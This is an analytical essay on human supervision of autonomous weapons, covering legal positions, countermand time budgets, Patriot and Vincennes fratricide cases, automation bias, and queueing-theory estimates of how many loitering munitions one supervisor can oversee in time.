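Israel has had radar-hunting munitions like the Harpy since the early 1990s. Planners might send one over a desert where the enemy has placed air defence radars. The target profile is an electronic emission, and air defence radars are military by nature. If intelligence shows that no civilian radar in the area uses similar signals and that no one lives or travels there, planners can make the legal judgements before launch. Those judgements may not hold for a nine-hour flight, because herders may cross the area or the enemy may park the radar beside a field hospital. Planners with good records of movement in the area could reasonably launch without a supervisor, but those relying on a week-old satellite picture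 should shorten the flight or keep a way to call the munition back.

Ship defence is easier in one respect, because every missile coming at a gun such as the Phalanx is a lawful target and no one needs to judge each one separately. It is harder in another, because a ship may keep its defences active for days while airliners and fishing boats pass. In 1988 the American Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. The case shows how much harder aircraft are to identify than sea-skimming missiles, but it is not an argument for or against automation, since people made the decision.

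The crew therefore needs the power to turn the automatic mode off, or restrict it to certain directions, when civilian traffic comes near. A separate veto over each shot adds less, since the law will rarely forbid shooting down a real missile. If the same gun is ashore next to a town, its rounds and the wreckage can also fall on the town. The planner can work out most of that risk before activation from the gun's position and the directions it can fire in.

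Suppose a brigade wants to send twenty loitering munitions over a town to destroy the enemy's armed pickup trucks. A pickup can change status just as a lorry can, and a bystander may walk round the corner at any moment. Planners cannot make the judgements in advance for trucks that nobody has found yet, and a judgement about one truck may stay valid for only seconds. Someone has to be able to stop each strike, and the argument about silence is a reason to require someone's approval for it as well.

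Some munitions can attack when no supervisor is able to countermand them. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition that can operate where jamming blocks radio control. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. Planners might still be able to make the necessary legal judgments in advance if it is used over a front line that civilians left long ago. They could not do so over an inhabited town, and no operator would be there to make those judgments during the attack.

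The table applies each argument to these cases. The entries are extensions of the arguments, and their authors might qualify them.

| Position | Radar hunter over empty desert | Ship defence against missiles | Loitering munitions over a town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boothby | No supervisor needed if civilians are predictably absent | No supervisor needed in an empty sea; needed near civilian traffic | Unlawful unless someone can take precautions after launch |
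| Jensen | No human needed, but the weapon must be able to cancel | The same | No human needed in principle, but the weapon must be able to do the full analysis |
| McFarland | Good information at launch may be enough | The crew needs a picture of the traffic and a way to stop firing | People need live information and a way to stop each strike |
| ICRC | People can judge before activation; supervision still recommended | The same, with a crew able to intervene and deactivate | People must judge the actual circumstances of each attack |

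The disagreement over the desert case is mostly about whether the launch needs a safeguard in case something goes wrong. Boothby would let planners launch a munition that no one can recall. Jensen's text, taken literally, would forbid this unless the munition could call off an attack by itself, which is an odd result for an author so sceptical of human control. The ICRC would want new law to require a supervisor, but would not necessarily call the launch a breach of existing law.

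None of the arguments permits today's munitions to search for and attack targets over the town unsupervised, based on a target profile alone. The disagreement is over what would change that. Jensen would accept a machine that passed a demanding legal review. McFarland would still ask whether the people responsible could learn of a failure and act on it, though a more reliable machine would lower the risk they have to manage. The ICRC would not accept the machine's judgement however well the machine performed, because it holds that the decision belongs to people.

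## Checking that a countermand can take effect in time

Once planners have decided that someone must be able to stop the weapon, they need to check that this person can do so before it fires. A stop button is not enough, because the supervisor must also learn of the nomination, recognise that it is wrong and get an order back to the weapon within the intervention window. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, explains that a person who can intervene in principle will still be late in practice, because communications take time and so does working out that the system is going wrong and what to do about it.

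### From the nomination to the abort

In the case of the farmer's lorry, the drone must first send its nomination to the operator's screen early enough for her to respond. It must also send something she can check. A label reading "launcher, 94% match" gives her no way to test the software's conclusion, but a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings might show the irrigation pipes.

She then has to notice the alert, which depends on where she is looking, what else she has to do and whether the alarm sounds different from routine ones. To understand what she sees, she needs background the drone may not have, such as whether farmers use that track at that hour and what else the target profile tends to match.

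A supervisor needs standing authority to countermand a weapon on her own judgement. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, describes a failed request for permission by an Iranian missile crew near Tehran in January 2020. The crew had detected an aircraft and asked higher command for permission to fire, but jamming or heavy network traffic kept the request from getting through. With about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, the crew fired anyway and destroyed Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. If a supervisor had to ask permission to stop a weapon, her request could fail in the same way, and the weapon would fire while she waited.

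The operator's order then travels back over the link, and the weapon should confirm receipt. Whether the order can still take effect depends on the weapon. A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, but an unguided rocket cannot be stopped once it is fired.

Some weapons engage targets too quickly for a countermand to take effect. Bode and Watts list several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun and the Pantsir-S1, that reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it.

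### A budget of twenty seconds

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. The intervention window is 20 seconds. The supervisor needs 8 seconds to understand the picture, 4 to decide and 1 to act. The link takes 2 seconds in total, one in each direction. The slack is whatever remains:

20 − (8 + 4 + 1 + 2) = 5 seconds

The supervisor needs some of the slack to notice the alert, because the budget so far allows no time for that. If she looks up three seconds after the alert appears, she can stop the strike with two seconds left, but if she looks up after six seconds, she is too late even if she does everything else perfectly.

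| Situation | Link | Understanding | Deciding and acting | Left for noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 2 s | 8 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Link slows | 6 s | 8 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| Picture is ambiguous | 2 s | 14 s | 5 s | None: 1 s too late |
| Both | 6 s | 14 s | 5 s | None: 5 s too late |

Jamming might slow the link by forcing the radio to resend messages. Branches might hide half the vehicle, so the supervisor has to wait for the drone to circle for a clearer view. Either problem uses up most or all of the slack.

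The average time can fit the window even when some countermands would arrive too late. Suppose the supervisor always notices within 3 seconds, and that 80 of every 100 nominations show a clear picture while 20 are ambiguous. The clear ones take 18 seconds in total and the ambiguous ones 24. The average is 19.2 seconds, which fits the window, yet one countermand in five would arrive too late. The weapon is also most likely to be wrong in the ambiguous cases, since whatever confuses the supervisor may well have caused an error in the software.

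A late order can still limit the harm. In Scharre's worst case, a weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. A supervisor who misses the first shot may still prevent the second, but too late to protect the people at the first target.

A military should slip wrong nominations without warning into a long and mostly uneventful watch, using the crew and radio link it would use in the field. Testers should count how many wrong nominations the crew stops before the window closes. They should also count how many correct ones it stops, because a supervisor who cancels everything would stop every wrong one. The number of trials also matters, because a crew that stops 20 wrong nominations out of 20 could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

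### Why people with enough time still do not intervene

The time budget is based on a supervisor who is alert, understands the situation and is willing to doubt the machine. A supervisor who loses vigilance notices problems more slowly, and one with poor situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next) takes longer to understand them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, adds no delay. A biased supervisor finishes well inside the window and lets the strike go ahead, so a test that measures only speed would not detect the bias.

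It is hard to stay vigilant when almost nothing happens. After Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, an American general asked how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of working with the Patriot system, answers that sustained monitoring is tiring mental work and that he considers it unrealistic to expect people to do it well for long periods.

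An operator can wait years for the moment when they have to act. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* quotes General Dan Caine, who in June 2025 described the officer in charge of a Patriot crew defending an air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. The officer might be 25 or 26 and have deployed to the Middle East repeatedly without knowing when an attack would come. An early warning operator in the next seat could announce the attack, but nobody warns the supervisor of an autonomous weapon that the next nomination will be a mistake.

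Long monitoring also erodes situation awareness. Hawley reports considerable evidence that when a machine has taken over people's tasks, they are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to resume control. They have to reconstruct what has been happening before they can judge what to do, and in a 20-second window they have 8 seconds for this.

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* makes the most detailed psychological case against a short veto. Sharkey, a computer scientist who chairs a group of academics campaigning for limits on military robots, relies on a long-established distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or a demand for a quick answer easily disrupts it. People can override their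 automatic responses by deliberating, but only if they have time.

Sharkey lists four weaknesses of automatic reasoning. People reasoning this way settle on one interpretation and suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour whatever they have been told, and ignore missing evidence. All four could affect the operator looking at the lorry. Because the word "launcher" is already on her screen, the long shape under the poplars looks like a launcher, and a man lifting pipes seems to be loading rockets. She does not ask why there are no soldiers nearby.

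Sharkey considers the fourth level of his five-level scale of human control, on-the-loop control with only a short time for a veto, unacceptable. He also rejects the third level, at which the computer picks a target and a person approves it. He cites a 2006 experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which participants supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight through a computer interface. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, participants who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

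That experiment tested approval, not a veto, so Sharkey is extending the result. This is reasonable, since a veto requires even less of the operator. But much of his argument concerns haste, and that part would be weaker if the operator had ten minutes to veto an attack. His other objection would still apply. The law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt, and he argues that a weapon that attacks by default undermines this kind of protection.

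*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two newer experiments in which people briefly saw images of enemies and civilians and decided whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds more often than not, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, even though the researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong. People had only a weak memory of the images to weigh against the robot's advice. A supervisor with a live picture should do better, though perhaps not if she has only a few seconds to look at it.

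Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short familiarisation course could leave them more biased than no course would. The participants were members of the public, however, and trained crews may behave differently.

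### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, with the operator on the loop. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and busier airspace, where its software was more likely to misidentify objects. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed its mind after using that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

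Three days into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the accident that followed. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot air defence system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

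The system sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen.

Sharkey cites the Patriot cases as errors caused by having to veto quickly. The Tornado case does not fit that description well, because the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. Bode and Watts also quote an account in which a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training made the decision. Whichever mode the battery was in, someone appears to have chosen to fire. The crew also had about four times the 15 seconds that the supervisor in the example needs for everything except noticing.

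The crew had enough time but lacked information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The board thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes in use. The aircraft did not respond on the other mode, probably because its transponder's power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. If that failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would not have saved the aircraft, but the board still counted their absence as a contributory factor.

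The board also criticised the software and the training. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, but the board thought they should have been based on what Iraq was known to have. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

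The American inquiry was less critical of the crew and the machine. US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence by the crew and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired. Hawley says they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, they put a person back in the loop using a switch that wasn't designed for that purpose.

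Eleven days later, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south after bombing targets in Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, an early warning aircraft was tracking both jets and had reported them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it did not match its tracks to that report and listed the jets as unknown. It then showed a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.

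The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how the mistake spread, based on Central Command's findings. One battery reported a missile, and the command centre designated the object as one. Seconds later, another battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was under threat. The operators became more confident with each report. Matching reports had misled Ramos in Afghanistan in the same way.

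The officer directing the battle then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare to fire. He had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired at once. CNA puts the delay at a few seconds and adds that the operator had not examined the track before giving the order. The missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

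The accounts conflict on two points. The Post's summary says that the command centre ordered two missiles launched, which makes the shot sound deliberate, while Hawley and CNA describe an automatic engagement. CNA says that Patriot misclassified the jet itself, whereas Hawley says that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track and that the interceptor sent after it homed in on the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, the second battery's report may have come from the same interference and so would not be independent confirmation.

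In Hawley's account, the officer did not understand what his order would do. A test of the stop button would not have revealed this, because he did not know there was anything to stop until a missile was in the air. He could still have aborted the missile, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

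### What the Pentagon's advisers blamed and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and almost certainly stopped every one. The board blamed the shoot-downs on poor friend-or-foe identification (IFF), air defence systems that did not share data, and operating methods better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war. Operation was "largely automatic", and crews had learned to trust the software.

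Trusting Patriot's missile warnings was dangerous because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days in which Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. At a hypothetical error rate of one flight in 10,000 mistaken for a missile, the system would classify friendly aircraft correctly 99.99% of the time. It would still produce about four false missile warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements were against allied aircraft.

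As an immediate fix after the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the rule protected aircraft by effectively taking Patriot out of use. Fortunately, Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

The Army told MIT Technology Review that it was changing hardware, software and tactics. It added oversight to the firing decision, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The head of Britain's Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot training was still not much longer, and that crews in operational tests made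 similar mistakes when events did not go as scripted.

In December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites one account of the Navy's investigation that says the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. Seck writes in *Five minutes of chaos* that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to avert it.

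### Iran Air Flight 655

The clearest case of people overriding good data is the cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors after the frigate's captain held his fire. The Navy had since given its captains more freedom to shoot first. The *Vincennes* broadcast warnings on channels that the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring, and the crew took his silence as a sign of hostility.

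The ship's operators told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system showed this. Bode and Watts think a change in its tracking number may explain the error. Aegis had first tracked the airliner as 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131 to match another ship's records. The old number went to a Navy attack aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who still looked up 4474 would have seen a plane descending. The officer responsible for air defence did not check, and the captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

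Four minutes is twelve times the window in the worked example, and Aegis needed a human decision before it fired. Neither the longer window nor the need for a human decision helped, because the people in charge believed they were under attack and wanted to shoot. The frigate *Sides* had the same radar data, but her captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane, though he was not fighting gunboats at the time.

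The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and blamed stress, among other things. Some analysts call the case "under-trust", the opposite of what happened with Patriot. Bode and Watts think that is too simple, because a display that silently reassigns a number is part of the cause. The Navy seems to have agreed at least in part, since it redesigned the displays after a seven-year research project. Even when the system holds the correct information, a supervisor can't use it to countermand an attack without seeing it and connecting it with the right target.

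### How often people misidentify targets themselves

CNA cites the US military's own record to argue against treating a human decision as a cure for mistaken attacks. Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%. A more recent example may be the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a single Kuwaiti pilot may have fired on all three while responding to Iranian drones, though the investigation was still under way. All six crew members survived.

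CNA's figures show that people often make this kind of mistake, including when they have plenty of time. The figures are shares of the harm done, not error rates, so they do not show how many targets people identified correctly. They also do not show whether a machine would have done better in the same places.

CNA's cases also mostly concern a different job, because the soldiers in them decided to fire. A supervisor on the loop can only stop a weapon, so her mistakes either let a wrong strike continue or spare a real target. If 4 of a weapon's 100 nominations are wrong and she catches half of them, two wrong strikes remain instead of four. Human fallibility is therefore a weak argument for removing her, though it argues strongly against letting a weapon make more mistakes on the assumption that she will catch them.

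CNA proposes moving human judgement earlier. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan paid more attention to the risk to civilians when planning operations and studied normal daily life in an area before attacking there. Soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure, and civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the mission.

But a check during the attack can still matter. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Uruzgan province watched a convoy for three and a half hours and mistook it for an enemy force. Imagery analysts had told the crew that children were present, but this information never reached the ground troops who were deciding whether to attack. Helicopters fired on the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people running from the vehicles in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear.

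## Calculating how many systems one person can supervise

The twenty-second budget for the farmer's lorry covered a single nomination. If a supervisor has several munitions in the air, another may nominate a tractor two valleys away while she is still studying the lorry, and the tractor's countdown runs while she finishes. How many munitions she can supervise depends on how often they require her attention and for how long each time.

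### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers usually start with an estimate called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without human attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

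Their example is a robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for a new instruction. Suppose it drives for 50 seconds on average and its user takes 10 seconds to redirect it. The robot needs her for 10 seconds in every 60, a sixth of her time, so she can keep six of them moving. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

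The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one robot runs by itself, and the "plus one" is that robot.

Now suppose, again for illustration, that a brigade sends up loitering munitions that each make one nomination every 240 seconds on average. Each nomination takes the supervisor 13 seconds of work, as the lorry did. The munition needs no attention for the other 227 seconds, so the formula gives:

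227 ÷ 13 + 1 ≈ 18.5

By this estimate, one person can supervise 18 munitions. Designers still use fan-out this way. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, describes fan-out as the measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people race to find targets in a maze with simulated robots. With the most capable of three types of robot, fan-out averaged 9.1 when the obstacle density was 22% and 5.1 when it was 35%. Lorries and tractors that resemble launchers would similarly reduce the number of munitions one person can supervise, because each lookalike can produce another nomination. A fan-out figure from a desert trial therefore does not show how many munitions one person could supervise in a town.

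Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time was consistently too high when they measured it by letting robots run alone, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust the robot. Interaction time, by contrast, is too low when measured with a single robot. It includes checking all the robots to choose one and recalling what that one was doing, as well as solving its problem and giving the command. Checking takes longer with more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ, so 13 seconds measured with one munition is probably too short when there are 18.

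### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

Basic fan-out has no term for waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two vehicles need help together, one of them has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this to the formula. (Cummings also ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites.)

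They distinguish three waits. A vehicle waits while the operator works out what to do with it, which they count as part of interaction time. It waits in a queue while she deals with other vehicles. It also waits if she has lost situation awareness and does not realise that it needs her. Their revised formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Here, waiting time is the sum of queue waits and waits caused by lost situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

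They tested the idea on 12 people, nine of them military officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. There were two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays. The simplest was a table of text. With the most automated, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Engineers call this management by exception, and it is effectively on-the-loop control.

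In the busier session, including waiting time in the calculation cut the estimated number of systems one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% fall was for management by exception, even though the computer did most of the work. Lost situation awareness caused far more delay than queues did, accounting for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

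One of the displays made things worse. It highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, lost track of the drones, and then faced several difficult problems together near the end.

The percentages are rough because only three people used each display and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. Reducing the 18 munitions by 36% and 67% would leave about 12 and 6, but the reductions could be quite different with another task and display.

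Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared both formulas' estimates with operators' actual performance. Twelve participants used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze within eight minutes, and they did best with between four and six. The basic fan-out formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams, because operators with eight robots left them alone for longer than operators with two, which lengthened the neglect times. The version with waiting times gave more consistent estimates, but they were too low. A military therefore cannot establish that a supervisor can handle ten munitions by timing her with two.

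### A late review stops nothing

The main problem with using fan-out for weapons is that it counts a delay in the operator's attention only as lost time, and better measurements would not solve this. That makes sense for Olsen and Goodrich's robot, which does no harm while it waits behind a tree and carries on when its user comes back. But if a supervisor opens a munition's picture ten seconds after the window for intervening closes, the munition has already hit its target.

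Basic fan-out also depends on perfect turn-taking. If 18 munitions made their nominations at even intervals, one would arrive every 13.3 seconds, and the supervisor would finish each review just before the next. But munitions make nominations when they find something, so two may arrive in the same second and then none for a minute. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, similarly criticize the measure for assuming that the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and meets no false alarms.

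Adding waiting time to the formula does not fix this. With 11 munitions and nominations arriving at random moments, the average wait in the queue is about 10 seconds. The revised formula then gives 227 ÷ (13 + 10) + 1, or about 11, so the supervisor would seem able to handle all 11 munitions. But she has only 5 seconds of slack in each window, and about half of the nominations would wait longer than that.

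For a weapon, the useful figure is the share of target nominations that the operator starts reviewing within the slack, which is the time a nomination can wait and still be fully reviewed before the weapon acts. Calculating this share requires queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### When nominations arrive at random

Suppose the fleet makes *a* nominations per second on average, at random moments. The supervisor notices each one as soon as she is free, reviews them in order of arrival, and spends exactly 13 seconds on each, so she is busy for a share *r* = 13*a* of the time. *M/G/1 queue*, a textbook chapter on this family of queues, shows that *r* must be less than one for the queue to reach a steady state. Otherwise, work arrives at least as fast as she can do it. With one nomination per munition every 240 seconds, *r* reaches one at 18.5 munitions, which is exactly the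 basic fan-out.

The case in which every job takes the same time is an old one. Janssen and Van Leeuwaarden (2008), in *Back to the roots of the M/D/s queue*, trace the version with several servers to 1917 and A. K. Erlang, a Danish pioneer of telephone traffic theory. With one supervisor and a short slack, the calculation takes only a few steps.

Let the backlog be the seconds of work ahead of a new nomination, and let P(*x*) be the share of the time when the backlog is *x* seconds or less. The supervisor is free when the backlog is zero, so P(0) = 1 − *r*. Each nomination adds 13 seconds of work. For any *x* below 13, a nomination that arrives when the backlog is at or below *x* always pushes it above *x*, and this happens *a* × P(*x*) times per second. The supervisor works off one second of backlog per second, so the backlog falls back through *x* at a rate equal to the slope of P at *x*.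 Over a long period it must fall through *x* as often as it rises through *x*. The slope of P therefore always equals *a* times P, which makes P an exponential curve:

P(*x*) = (1 − *r*)e^(*ax*)

A nomination gets a timely review if the backlog is 5 seconds or less when it arrives. The share that the supervisor reaches too late is:

1 − (1 − *r*)e^(5*a*)

With 12 munitions, *a* is 12 ÷ 240 = 0.05 and *r* is 0.65. The late share is 1 − 0.35 × 1.284, or about 55%. The supervisor is free when 35% of nominations arrive, and she is within 5 seconds of clearing her backlog when another 10% arrive.

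| Munitions | Share of time busy | Average wait | Reviewed too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.8 s | 7% |
| 4 | 22% | 1.8 s | 15% |
| 8 | 43% | 5.0 s | 33% |
| 12 | 65% | 12 s | 55% |
| 18 | 98% | 254 s | 96% |

With 18 munitions, the number from basic fan-out, the supervisor would work almost without a break and be late for nearly every nomination.

Two other common tests, measuring how busy the operator is and watching her work, would also approve fleets that are too large. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Twelve munitions is the largest fleet that stays below that level, and it leaves the supervisor more than a third of her time free. A commander watching her would often see her idle. But her free time does not help with nominations that arrive while she is busy.

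The other test uses the average wait. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats human oversight as a queue and calls a review "structurally too slow" if the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone can still undo the action. This is a sensible way to identify arrangements that cannot work, but, as with the time budget for one nomination, a good average can hide late reviews. With eight munitions, the average wait is just under 5 seconds, yet a third of the reviews are late.

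If the brigade decided instead that no more than 10% of reviews could be late, the formula would allow two munitions.

### Skipping reviews that can no longer help

A supervisor who reviews every nomination in order spends much of her time on vehicles that the munitions have already hit, while newer nominations pass their deadlines. She would do better to skip any nomination she no longer has time to review before its deadline.

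The same balance between rises and falls still holds below 5 seconds, so P(5) = P(0)e^(5*a*). But now only the nominations she reviews take up her time, and she is free for a larger share of it: P(0) = 1 − *r*P(5). Combining the two equations gives the share that she reviews in time:

e^(5*a*) ÷ (1 + *r*e^(5*a*))

If the operator can skip nominations, she misses about 12% of them when supervising 4 munitions and 30% when supervising 12. Skipping helps little with a small fleet, but with 12 munitions it almost halves the number she misses. The munitions still attack the targets she skips.

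To skip nominations this way, she needs a display that removes each one when only 13 seconds, the time a review takes, remain before her last chance to act. A display that shows only whether the munition has fired is worse, because she would start a 13-second review with 8 seconds left and the munition would fire before she finished. Barrer (1957), in *Queuing with Impatient Customers and Ordered Service*, written at the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, draws the same distinction between customers who leave only if service hasn't started by a deadline and customers who leave at the deadline even during service. If the supervisor abandons each review when the munition fires, a similar calculation shows that she misses about 14% of nominations with 4 munitions and 40% with 12.

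Skipping also requires the deadline to be available to the operator or her display. Gaver, Jacobs and Samorodnitsky, in *Modeling and Analysis of Uncertain Time-Critical Tasking Problems (UTCTP)*, study a harder case, in which possible enemies arrive with deadlines that the defender does not know. A munition's software should have a planned firing time, but the last moment at which the operator can countermand the attack also depends on the radio link, which may slow down without warning.

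### From late reviews to wrong strikes

Late reviews matter only if some nominations are wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 are, and that a supervisor who reviews a wrong nomination in time stops the strike four times out of five. The number of wrong strikes per 100 nominations is then 5 minus 4 times the share she reviews in time. If she reviews every nomination in time, the number is 1. With 12 munitions reviewed in order, the share is 0.45, so the number is 5 − 4 × 0.45, or 3.2.

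| How the supervisor works | 4 munitions | 12 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Reviews everything in order | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Abandons a review when the munition fires | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Skips nominations that are already too late | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Reviews every nomination in time | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*Wrong engagements per 100 nominations*

A supervisor of 12 systems who reviews nominations in order still prevents more than a third of the wrong strikes that would occur without her. But in a test that gave her one nomination at a time, the number of wrong strikes would be 1.0, and a commander who relied on that test would expect less than a third of the wrong strikes that actually occur.

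The larger fleet also makes more nominations: 12 munitions make 180 an hour, compared with 60 for four. If the operator reviews nominations in order, wrong strikes rise from about one an hour to nearly six. Tripling the fleet increases wrong strikes about sixfold because each nomination is also about twice as likely to end in one.

The supervisor who works in order eventually reviews every nomination, so a log that records only whether each review took place would show 100% supervision. The log would also have to record when she began each review and when the window closed to show which reviews were late.

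### What the example leaves out

Some of the assumptions make the results look worse than they should. A munition is unlikely to make a second nomination while its first is still waiting, so each nomination competes mainly with those from other munitions. Allowing for this lowers the late shares from about 15% to 11% with 4 munitions, and from about 55% to 49% with 12. It would also let the brigade use three munitions instead of two under its 10% limit. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so nominations keep coming at the same rate only if the brigade replaces each spent munition at once. An experienced supervisor might also clear an obvious target at a glance, or stop several munitions with one command if they have all mistaken the same lorry for a launcher.

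Other assumptions make the results look better. The table below changes them one at a time for a supervisor who reviews everything in order.

| Change to the example | Late with 4 munitions | Late with 12 munitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 55% |
| She takes 3 seconds to notice each alert | 19% | 61% |
| Other work takes 30 seconds every five minutes on average | 24% | 67% |
| Unlike systems add 3 seconds to each review | 24% | 78% |
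| One picture in five is ambiguous and takes 6 seconds longer | 34% | 70% |
| Nominations arrive in pairs | 59% | 80% |

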